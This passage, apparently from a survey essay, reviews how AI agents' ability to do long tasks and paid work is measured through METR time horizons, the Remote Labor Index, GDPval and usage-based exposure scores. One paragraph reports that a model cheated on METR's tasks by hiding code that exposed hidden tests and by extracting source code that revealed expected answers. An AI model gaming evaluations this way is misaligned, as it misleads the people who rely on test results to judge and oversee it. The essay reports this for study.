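*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced METR's time horizon in March 2025, tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people from two seconds to eight hours. Agents succeeded less often on tasks that take people longer. The best models at the time finished nearly all the tasks that take people under four minutes, and fewer than a tenth of those that take more than about four hours. In a shorter account with the same title, METR (2025) suggests that agents have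 more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step.

METR's logistic curve is easier to read when one writes it in terms of the horizon $h$:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{b}$$

As before, $p$ is the probability of success and $t$ the human time, and $b$ determines how steeply success falls with length. Suppose the horizon $h$ is two hours and $b$ is 1. The odds of success are then 4 to 1 on a 30-minute task, a probability of 80%, and 1 to 4 on an eight-hour task, a probability of 20%. With a smaller $b$, an agent with the same horizon would fail more of the short tasks and succeed at more of the long ones. Fithian found that a single value of $b$ for all AI systems predicts their results on unseen tasks better than a separate value for each, so task length seems to matter about as much for new systems as for old ones.

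| AI system | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4 minutes |
| o3 (2025) | about 2 hours |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | about a work week, on a newer set of tasks |

In the 2025 paper, the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's latest measurements, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), show faster growth. The doubling time is now about 3.6 months, as Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). At that rate, the horizon would grow about tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the earlier rate.

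### Few long tasks, rough human times

Few of METR's tasks are long, and the estimates for strong agents depend on those few. In its February progress report, METR (2026) acknowledged that most tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. By then it had enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but it called even this version nearly saturated. In May it added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When an agent succeeds at almost everything, the curve is fitted to few failures, so a handful of long tasks determine where it crosses 50%, and one faulty task could move the estimate by hours.

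Many of the human times are rough too. Fithian reports that METR had no valid timing for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's figure instead. Faisal reports that most human times in the November set are estimates.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty about how long tasks take people through the whole calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. If all the human times were off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's human times also leave out people's failed attempts, and including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Other corrections would lower the horizons. For example, METR notes that top engineers would finish faster than the people it paid.

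Most such errors do not affect the trend. If every human completion time is twice what it should be, every horizon is too, and the ratio between two models' horizons stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the trend. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, long tasks look shorter than they are and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

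Cheating also affects the estimates. When METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the tasks in June, it detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested in the same agent setup. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions that exposed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that showed the expected answer. METR concluded that the estimated horizon depended heavily on how it counted the runs with cheating. Counting them as failures is better than counting them as successes, but it may still understate what an agent can do, because the agent might have solved some of those tasks honestly.

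### Why long tasks go wrong

Agents don't get tired, so something other than the hours must make long tasks hard for them. A researcher with experience at METR describes five possible explanations on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI.

The simplest is that errors pile up. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, suggested that an agent might run a constant risk $r$ of a fatal mistake at each step, so that its chance of finishing $n$ steps is

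$$p = (1-r)^n$$

With a 1% risk of failure per step, an agent would finish about half of 69-step tasks and about 37% of 100-step tasks. Errors probably explain part of the pattern, but the constant-risk model fits poorly, because the failure rate estimated from agents' runs falls as the task goes on. The model also can't explain why horizons differ so much between fields. It is hard to reconcile with Fithian's finding that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, though human minutes may be a poor guide to how many steps an agent takes.

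Long tasks also tend to be less well defined. A one-minute programming task might be a ten-line function, which is either right or wrong. An eight-hour task involves choices about design, and a month-long one usually involves talking to whoever wants the software. If agents lack judgment about such choices, they will do worse on longer tasks even if they make no more slips per hour.

The other three explanations concern the agents more than the tasks. Long tasks may need specialist know-how that models lack, though the researcher doubts that this matters much for METR's tasks, where models seem to have plenty. Developers train models mostly on short tasks, so a model that has already produced millions of words is in an unfamiliar situation and may start to imitate its own earlier mistakes. Agents also misjudge how long they are taking and often persist with an approach that isn't working.

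Whether agents fail because small errors accumulate or because they have poor judgment matters for jobs. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step and a person can quickly check its work every 25 steps. Each stretch then succeeds about 78% of the time, and the agent can repeat the ones that fail. It needs about 1.3 attempts per stretch on average, so a task it would usually fail alone becomes practical with roughly 30% more computing plus some checking. If the problem is poor judgment, these checks don't solve it, because the checker has to supply the judgment and may end up doing the hard part of the job.

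### Sixteen ways for a task to be messy

Kwa and colleagues knew their tasks were tidier than real work, and in the 2025 paper they tried to measure how much this mattered. They listed 16 "messiness factors", ways in which real tasks are harder than test tasks, such as mistakes the agent cannot undo, mistakes that are hard to notice, and a need to coordinate with other people in real time. A task's messiness score is the number of factors that apply to it. The claim letter would score several points, since a wrong clause can go unnoticed for weeks and no program can check whether the letter is good.

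The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Agents did worse on messier tasks than length alone would predict, and each additional messiness factor was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. But success on messier and cleaner tasks improved at a similar rate over time.

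Both critics and defenders of the time horizon can cite these results. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. That figure is out of date, because it covers models from early 2025, the best of which had a horizon of only about an hour. Models improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves, which supports extrapolating the trend. But no task had more than half of the messiness factors, so the similarity may not hold for jobs that have most of them.

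The messiness scores compare different tasks, which may differ in ways the factors don't capture. METR has also run more controlled tests that keep the work the same and change only the grading. According to METR, agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of a program checking it. In a 2025 experiment, METR had an agent attempt 18 tasks from open-source software projects. Its code passed the projects' automatic tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was good enough to use without changes. METR later ran a similar test on SWE-bench, a benchmark made of real bug fixes. Maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, rejected about half of the fixes that had passed the automatic tests, citing poor code quality and failure to follow the project's conventions.

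These gaps arise because automatic tests leave out much of what maintainers care about. Task length and agent ability can't explain them, because both graders saw the same code. Maintainers also reject some fixes by human programmers, so not all of the rejections reflect a weakness of AI. Still, a benchmark score could be off by a factor of two as an estimate of the share of work an employer would accept, even in software.

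### Cheap checks and familiar methods

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that AI agents do best on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and require few new ideas. Researchers call this uneven performance the "capabilities spike".

Reinforcement learning gives a reason to expect AI to do better on work that is easy to check, since a program that checks answers can easily supply millions of rewards. The RL Feasibility Index gives verifiable tasks high scores for this reason. Epoch AI found that AI progress has sped up on measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where correctness is easy to check, but cautions that other work may not have seen the same speedup.

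MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI, also fits the pattern. Agents rebuild an existing program so that the copy behaves like the original, and they do better on this than on METR's main set of tasks. METR has speculated that this is because the specification is precise and checkable, because companies already train on similar work, or both. These causes are hard to separate because companies find it easiest to train on tasks that a program can check.

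In 2026, an analysis posted on LessWrong directly tested Greenblatt's claim and competing claims on METR's own data. The author gave GPT-5.4 access to each task's environment, with the tools an agent would have, and asked it to grade the task on about 25 factors, most of them yes or no. The factors included whether the agent can check its exact score with little effort, whether the task requires new ideas, and whether it resembles what companies train models on.

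To see whether a task was unusually hard for AI, the author compared agents' results with what the time-horizon curve predicted from the task's length. For task $i$ and model $j$, the residual is

$$r_{ij} = \bar{y}_{ij} - \hat{p}_j(t_i)$$

where $\bar{y}_{ij}$ is the model's success rate on the task and $\hat{p}_j(t_i)$ is the curve's prediction. If the curve gives a model a 60% chance and it succeeds in five runs out of six, the residual is about +0.23. The author averaged the residuals over four models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex) and checked whether any factor went with high or low values.

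Almost none of the factors had a clear effect. The author had named three in advance as the most promising, including a version of Greenblatt's claim. Their effects were small, with wide margins of error, and one was the opposite of what the author predicted. Among the rest, the one that stood out was "only known approaches", which means that an agent can solve the task by repeatedly combining methods it knows from training or finds in the materials provided. This factor was barely significant, and on only one of the three statistics the author used.

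The author still believes in the capabilities spike and gives many possible reasons for the null result. GPT-5.4's grades may be wrong, because some factors are vague and the author spot-checked only a few ratings. A yes-or-no answer loses information. Cheating runs count as failures, and some human times are poor. Several factors may also matter at once and overlap in complicated ways.

The most convincing reason on the list is that METR's tasks are too much alike. Nearly all of them are software tasks that a program can grade. If verifiability hardly varies, nobody can measure its effect. The standard error of an estimated effect for a yes-or-no factor is proportional to

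$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,\pi(1-\pi)}}$$

where $n$ is the number of tasks and $\pi$ is the share with the property. If 95% of tasks had it instead of half, the margin of error would be about 2.3 times as wide. A factor could matter a great deal in the economy and still be invisible here. The result is therefore weak evidence against Greenblatt's claim about work in general, and somewhat stronger evidence that the differences *within* software benchmarks are not as simple as the slogan suggests.

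After reading transcripts of agents' runs, the author suspects that a software task is easy for AI if it closely resembles what companies train on, or if the agent can improve its score in small steps without ever having to abandon an approach. The author links both properties to agents' trouble coming up with new ideas. A proper test of these guesses would change a single property of one task, for instance by hiding the score from half of the runs. The factor analysis and the messiness ratings only compared tasks that already differed in many ways.

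### Novelty as a moving weakness

At the start of 2026, AI agents seemed likely to keep struggling with unfamiliar tasks. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts an agent in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%.

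By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, Mowshowitz reported the same month. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a run with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The model and the test were the same in both Astra runs, so the setup alone accounted for the difference of about 30 points. Some of what looks like a model's trouble with novelty may be a problem with the software around it, which is much easier to fix.

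An economist who added "unfamiliar rules" in March to a list of features that resist AI would have had to remove it within eight months. By comparison, Frey and Osborne's claim that originality is a bottleneck to automation took about ten years to look doubtful.

The ARC scores show progress on novel tasks only where feedback is quick, so they don't show that novelty has stopped mattering everywhere. An ARC-AGI-3 environment responds to every move, and a program can score the result, but someone choosing a new line of research may wait a year to learn whether the choice was good. Greenblatt's phrase "novel ideation" covers both kinds of novelty.

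### Work that no program can grade

METR's November update includes a few tasks that no program can grade. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Nobody can yet say whether this kind of work follows a trend like the one for software, because there are so few tasks and one organization's staff judged the evaluations.

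METR qualifies its judgments of single models in the same way. METR (2026) called Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". METR based this mainly on information from Anthropic and on strong results in one exercise, a version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how the company's agents do on work that employees give them, rather than on tasks designed as tests. The agents complete 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models. All of this is computer work at one company, so the agents' success evidently depends a great deal on the kind of task.

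The 46% is also far below what METR's chart suggests. With a horizon of 40 hours and $b$ equal to 1, as in the earlier example, an agent should succeed at a three-hour task about 93% of the time. This comparison is rough, since the true slope may differ and OpenAI's figure may include weaker models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a more careful comparison at 80% success. The horizon on internal work is about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, but Naam got them by converting scores on an index of many benchmarks into METR horizons, not from METR's own tests of the same models. Employees may also give agents some tasks that nobody could finish. Even if these problems inflated the gap fivefold, METR-style estimates would still be more than six times too long. In a separate test,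 Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that no model met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

Outside software, the time a task takes people may be a poor guide to whether AI can do it. Fithian notes that when METR tried its method on video-understanding tasks, human time had little relation to AI success. Mertens and colleagues found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Knowing that an AI has a time horizon of a work week may therefore help very little in predicting which tasks it could take over from a claims clerk, whose work is mostly short letters and telephone calls.

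## Benchmarks built from paid work

To learn whether agents could take over jobs outside software, several teams since 2025 have given them work that people do for pay. Humans judged most of the results. The best scores range from 16% on one test to 85% on another.

### Commissioned freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is a set of 240 projects, most of them real jobs from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. Researchers from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, hired 358 experienced freelancers to supply samples of past work (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The researchers collected 550 projects and dropped those that were incomplete or unsuitable. Each remaining project has a brief, the files a worker needs and the finished work the professional delivered.

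The projects took people a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5, and their average price was $633. They cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including video, architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. One project was to make, working from photographs, a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features.

The researchers left out work that needs a team or contact with the client, such as tutoring, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also excluded content writing because AI could already do many of its projects, which makes the index harder for AI than a random sample of freelance jobs would be, at least in that respect.

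Three people compare the files an AI agent submits for each project with the professional's version. They judge whether the AI's work meets the brief as well as the professional's does and whether a reasonable client would accept it, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work passes.

Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time. That is weak evidence, because two judges who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would also agree about 94% of the time. The follow-up checks are better evidence. The researchers re-examined every deliverable that the judges had accepted, and two of them re-judged 50 random cases and found no mistaken rejections. Still, a sample of 50 can't rule out mistaken rejections in up to about 6% of cases, which is higher than every score in 2025.

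### From six projects to 38

The table gives selected scores from Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The last column converts each rate into a number of projects out of 240.

| AI system | Period | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | October 2025 | 0.8% | 2 |
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 1.7% | 4 |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | By February 2026 | 3.8% | 9 |
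| Claude Opus 4.6 | By February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |

The Center for AI Safety first published a score of 16.1% for Fable 5. That score covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation was complete, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Counting the other 22 projects as failures would give 14.6%. Companies have released stronger models since July, so 15.8% probably understates what agents can do now.

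The 2025 scores differ by only a few projects, which could be chance. The rise to 15.8% is too large to be chance, but better models may not account for all of it, because the test conditions also changed. In 2025, some agents had a one-hour limit, and spending was capped at $30 per project. The Center for AI Safety's July 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, reports that agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which has higher prices. A second agent acted as a demanding client, and the first revised its work until the second was satisfied or the budget ran out.

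Two comparisons suggest that the models matter more than the setup. The three models tested in July had similar conditions, but their scores ranged from 6.3% to 15.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 completed only nine projects, although Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, that it had already been given extra time and software.

### What the failures look like

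Mazeika and colleagues sorted the judges' written reasons from about 400 evaluations in 2025. A deliverable could have more than one problem.

| Problem | Share of deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupt, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistency between files | 14.8% |

One agent delivered an eight-second video when the brief asked for eight minutes. Others drew childlike pictures out of simple shapes, or showed a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents' inability to check and fix their own work, especially in architecture, games and other projects where checking the work means viewing and interacting with it.

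The few projects that agents completed successfully were mostly creative. Agents matched or beat the professional on some sound effects, audio mixing, logos and advertisements, and they also did well at writing reports and coding interactive charts. The successful projects also paid less than average. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only 1.2% of the total dollar value.

By July 2026, the faults were harder to spot. One client wanted an engagement ring redrawn with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's version was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. The Center for AI Safety shows three Fable 5 deliverables in its update and considers none of them good enough to give to a client.

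### When an AI does the judging

Human judging is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried replacing the judges with an AI agent that opens the human and AI versions of each project and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The team adjusted the agent's pass mark until its results on four earlier models matched the human judges' average pass rate of 3.3%. The agent was far too lenient on newer models, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables when people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's when people passed 8.3%.

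If a company used this judge to decide which of GPT-5.5's work to send to clients, about two-thirds of the work it approved would be bad, even if it passed every good deliverable. The judge would be more useful for comparing models, since it ranked them in nearly the same order as people did.

On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this. The Center for AI Safety argues that AI judges miss such flaws because checking for them requires operating professional software, which is what agents are worst at. If so, a company can't rely on another agent to check the work until agents get better at using the software.

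### Office work from 44 occupations

AI systems score far higher on GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the largest total pay among those done mostly on computers, defined as at least 60% digital tasks in O\*NET. The 44 occupations include compliance officers, film editors, social workers and concierges.

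Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the professional's own answer. In one, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to combine two field reports into one about an insurance claim. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compare the AI's work with the professional's without being told which is which, and judge which is better or whether they tie. Each comparison takes over an hour. The experts may sometimes have guessed which work was the AI's, because AI systems have recognizable styles and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

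In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of the time. It was strongest on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. GPT-5 also did best on plain text, and Opus 4.1 on every other kind of file, including PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. In some sectors every model did badly, but in government, retail and wholesale trade the strongest came close to the professionals. In software development, experts usually preferred the work of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 to the human version, as Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports.

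Scores on GDPval have risen quickly. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied 74% of comparisons. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, omit GDPval, perhaps because little room for improvement remains. The research firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 1861 on it, more than 100 points above Fable 5. Brand and Burnham describe this version as comparing models only with one another, so its scores can't show how close the models are to professionals.

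Other experts re-examined GPT-5's losing entries and rated 29% of them bad or worse, including about 3% that would be catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis. They thought 23% were better than the human version. Most of the rest were usable but weaker, so a loss on GDPval often does not mean the work was useless.

A simple change of prompt reduced some of the failures. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to convert its files to images and check them before submitting. The share of runs in which it inspected its work rose from 15% to 97%, and experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. Serious formatting errors still affected 64% of its PowerPoint files, down from 86%.

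### The cost of checking

GPT-5 finished GDPval tasks about 90 times as fast as the experts, but someone still has to check the result. Patwardhan and colleagues do the same sum as in the claim letter example, with measured times. On average, an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task alone and 109 to review the model's version. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, and its work was good enough 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the rest from scratch, the expected time in minutes is

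$$4.5 + 109 + (1 - 0.39) \times 404 \approx 360$$

which makes the expert only 1.12 times as fast as before. With GPT-4o, whose work was good enough 12.5% of the time, the expert would be slower than without any AI.

If reviewing still took 109 minutes, a model that succeeded 85% of the time would make the expert about 2.3 times as fast, and a perfect model about 3.6 times as fast. Once models succeed often enough, most further gains would have to come from faster reviewing. Reviewing may be faster in practice than it was for these graders, who were seeing each task for the first time. But the calculation leaves out the consequences of mistakes the reviewer misses.

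### Workers rate 60,000 answers

Both benchmarks cover few occupations or kinds of project. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, using 6,648 tasks from O\*NET. They had GPT-4 screen the database for tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of a person's time. They then collected up to two concrete examples of each task and gave each example to five of 41 language models. People with experience of the work rated the more than 60,000 answers on a nine-point scale, where 7 or higher means that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

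Across all the models, including small and older ones, 60% of answers scored at least 7. About half scored at least 8, the quality of an average worker, and 27% reached 9, which is better than average. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from 60% in the spring of 2024 to over 70% by the autumn of 2025. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030. They consider this an upper bound, since it assumes progress continues at the same pace.

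Success rates vary little between kinds of job, from 49.8% for legal work to 69% for installation, maintenance and repair. Office and administrative support, which includes claims clerks, is at 63.9%. AI does better on mechanics' tasks than on lawyers', but the study covers only the part of a mechanic's job that consists of text, such as writing up a repair. A high success rate there is weak evidence of how much of the whole job AI could take over.

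### Length outside software

Mertens and colleagues fit the same kind of curve as METR to their ratings and find that AI success rates fall much less as tasks get longer. When a task takes people ten times as long, the log odds of success drop by 0.27, compared with 1.08 when they analyze METR's data. An AI that succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks would succeed on about 53% of ten-hour tasks by their estimate and about 34% by the estimate from METR's data.

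This flat slope makes time horizons nearly meaningless for such work. If the success rate rose from 60% to 66%, the length of task that the AI can do at a given success rate would grow tenfold. Mertens and colleagues calculate that this length doubles every 2.7 months, but because of the flat slope they prefer to measure progress by the success rate.

The flatness may partly come from the test itself. The models could write at most 700 words, and the prompt had to contain everything they needed. A task that takes a person a week usually involves gathering information and producing more than a page or two, and the test removes much of that work. Mertens and colleagues also considered errors in the reported times, but the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the gap.

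The Remote Labor Index has neither the word limit nor the short prompts, but the Center for AI Safety still found that success rates were flat or slightly higher on longer projects. A project can take a person many hours because of fiddly detail that an agent may get through in minutes. Transcribing music or playtesting a game can be quick for a professional but beyond current agents.

On GDPval, success did fall as tasks got longer. It also falls sharply on OSWorld 2.0, a test of 108 computer tasks on software and imitation websites, including an insurance claims portal. According to Clark, in *Import AI 464*, the best system fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks, and agents struggled most when they had to recover hidden information, resolve conflicts in it or adapt to changing requirements. The likeliest explanation for the difference is that length lowers success when the steps depend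 on one another and the agent has to keep track of them. The number of hours alone doesn't show whether a task has such steps.

### Why the scores differ so much

The table compares the four tests. The fourth column shows how long the work takes people. The scores are the best published ones, except in the last row.

| Test | Work | Information given | Human time | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
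| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | Only what the project needs | 29 hours on average | People, comparing with the professional's version | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| GDPval | Documents and files from 44 occupations | Only what the task needs, plus the web | 7 hours on average | Experts, comparing blind with the professional's version | 84.9% (April 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law | Needed files mixed with irrelevant ones | 2 hours on average | An AI, using a list of facts to check | 30% (February 2026) |
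| Mertens and colleagues | Text tasks from O\*NET | Everything in the prompt | Mostly 1 to 10 hours | Experienced workers, on a nine-point scale | 60% (average of 41 models) |

The gap between the Remote Labor Index and GDPval comes mostly from the kind of work they include. GDPval consists mainly of research and writing tasks, which language models do well. The Remote Labor Index consists mainly of projects that produce videos, 3D models, drawings and sound, and it leaves out much of the writing that freelancers do. Agents are poor at seeing or hearing what they have made, so they miss faults that a client would notice at once.

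The grading rules also differ, in ways that could either lower or raise GDPval scores. A usable GDPval deliverable can still lose because the professional's was better. But GDPval's graders agree with one another only 71% of the time, and random errors raise low scores. To use invented numbers, if an AI matched the professional on 5% of tasks and graders got one verdict in five wrong, the AI would score 23%. On the Remote Labor Index, majority votes and the checks on accepted work remove most such errors. Grading noise could therefore have raised the weaker models' scores on GDPval, but it can't explain a score of 85%, since random errors lower high scores.

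Both tests provide a self-contained brief, so that does not explain this gap. The lack of one may help explain the low scores on APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor. Its tasks are short and produce mostly text, but the agent has to find what it needs in folders that also contain duplicates and other clients' files. The scores may also be low because Mercor's experts used language models to make the tasks harder, or because, as Brand and Burnham suspect, the clumsy set of 79 tools held agents back. The 30% score is also old. On Mercor's software benchmark, Fable 5 scored 65.5% in June, against 45.3% for Opus 4.8, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026).

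### What a perfect score would leave out

Brand and Burnham argue that even top scores on the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents would not mean that AI could automate whole professions. In all three, the agent gets one set of instructions, works alone and hands in one result. The Remote Labor Index's instructions also prohibit agents from asking questions. Workers, by contrast, usually have to find out what a client wants, ask questions, and fit their work to a company's policies and earlier decisions.

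An experiment by Patwardhan and colleagues supports this argument. They shortened GDPval's prompts to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find a number in the files or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse and had particular trouble working out the missing context. An incomplete claim file would cause the same difficulty. GDPval avoids such cases because it leaves out tasks that depend on tacit knowledge or talking to other people.

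Brand and Burnham still expect progress on these tests to track how useful AI is. They compare this work with programming, where benchmarks also cover a narrow slice of the job but coding agents have changed how people do it. Programmers now spend less time writing code and more time planning, delegating and checking. If the same happens in consulting or design, a rising score would be a good sign that AI is doing more of the execution while a person still runs the project. The reviewing times on GDPval suggest that checking could then take up much of the working day.

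Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes Fable 5, draws a stronger conclusion. Clark asks what will happen to online employment when the automation rate reaches 80%, and bets that AI will improve faster than people can find new things they do better than AI does. Clark could be right, but the automation rate can't show whether that is so, because the index leaves out the client contact and teamwork that people might move into.

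The objection about self-contained briefs is weakest for freelancers. They often start with little more than a brief and some files, so the Remote Labor Index is closer to their job than GDPval is to a claims clerk's. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* already reports a shift in what freelancers' clients ask for and larger budgets for projects that involve AI. A company that already sends out self-contained projects could switch to an agent without reorganizing, but an insurer would first have to write down what its clerks know.

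## Records of real AI use

Companies that run AI systems keep logs of what their customers ask for. These logs are a third kind of evidence about which work AI can do, alongside raters' judgments of task descriptions and evaluators' tests on a fixed set of tasks. Because customers choose the tasks, the logs show adoption, which rubrics and benchmarks can't measure. The logs also depend on who the customers are and what they think is worth trying.

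### From conversations to observed exposure

Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, used the company's logs to build a score they call observed exposure. The logs cover conversations in Claude's chat product and requests through its API, the interface that lets companies build Claude into their own software. Anthropic's software matches each conversation or request to an O\*NET task. A task counts only if it appears at least 100 times in work-related use and if Eloundou and colleagues' rubric puts it in E1 or E2. Mouchel and colleagues write a task's score as

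$$r_i = \mathbf{1}[U_i \ge 100] \times \mathbf{1}[\beta_i \ge 0.5] \times \alpha_i$$

where $U_i$ is the number of work-related uses and $\beta_i$ is the rubric score with half credit for E2. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $\alpha_i$ runs from 0.5, when people work through the task with Claude, to 1, when they hand it over completely. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes, which Claude estimates.

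For example, an invented job has three tasks. The first takes half the working time and is rated E1, and people always hand it to Claude, so it scores 1. The second takes 30% of the time, and people always do it together with Claude, so it scores 0.5. The third takes 20%. People use Claude for it thousands of times, but the rubric rates it E0, so it scores 0. The job's observed exposure is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0, or 0.65.

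Computer programmers have the highest score, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers score 67%. 30% of American workers, including cooks, motorcycle mechanics and bartenders, are in occupations that score zero. Even in the most exposed fields, AI is used for far less than the work the rubric rates as exposed. The rubric rates 94% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations as exposed, and Claude covers 33% of it.

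### Two kinds of zero

Most tasks score zero. Mouchel and colleagues found recorded use for only 7.6% of the tasks they could match. Some tasks score zero because AI can't help with them, and others because people use a different product or haven't started using AI for them yet. Massenkoff and McCrory give the example of authorizing drug refills for pharmacies. They agree with the rubric's rating of this task as fully exposed, but they had not seen anyone use Claude for it.

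The filter taken from the rubric produces other zeros, because a task that the 2023 ratings put in E0 always scores zero, however many people use Claude for it. Mouchel and colleagues point out that the usage measure therefore depends partly on the theoretical measure that researchers use it to evaluate. The filter is sensible in that the software that matches conversations to tasks makes mistakes, and asking how to give a lecture is different from giving one. It also excludes little so far, since E0 tasks account for only 3% of Claude use, against 68% for E1. But any tasks that the raters wrongly thought were safe would be in that 3%, and the share could grow as AI improves, because the ratings are based on the models of early 2023.

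### Agreement with official job projections

Massenkoff and McCrory compared observed exposure with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. They found that occupations with observed exposure 10 percentage points higher have projected growth about 0.6 points lower. An occupation with the same observed exposure as programmers would thus have projected growth about 4.5 points lower over the decade than one with none. Eloundou and colleagues' rubric scores show no such relationship, so the usage records add information about projected growth.

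Massenkoff and McCrory call the agreement between the exposure score and the government's employment forecast "some validation" and the relationship slight. Nobody yet knows how employment will change by 2034. The government's analysts may also have lowered their projections for programmers and customer service staff because they could see the same AI products being sold for that work. Massenkoff and McCrory note that past official projections added little to a simple extrapolation of earlier trends. They also found no clear difference in unemployment since ChatGPT's release between the most exposed workers and those with no exposure.

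### Copilot's applicability scores

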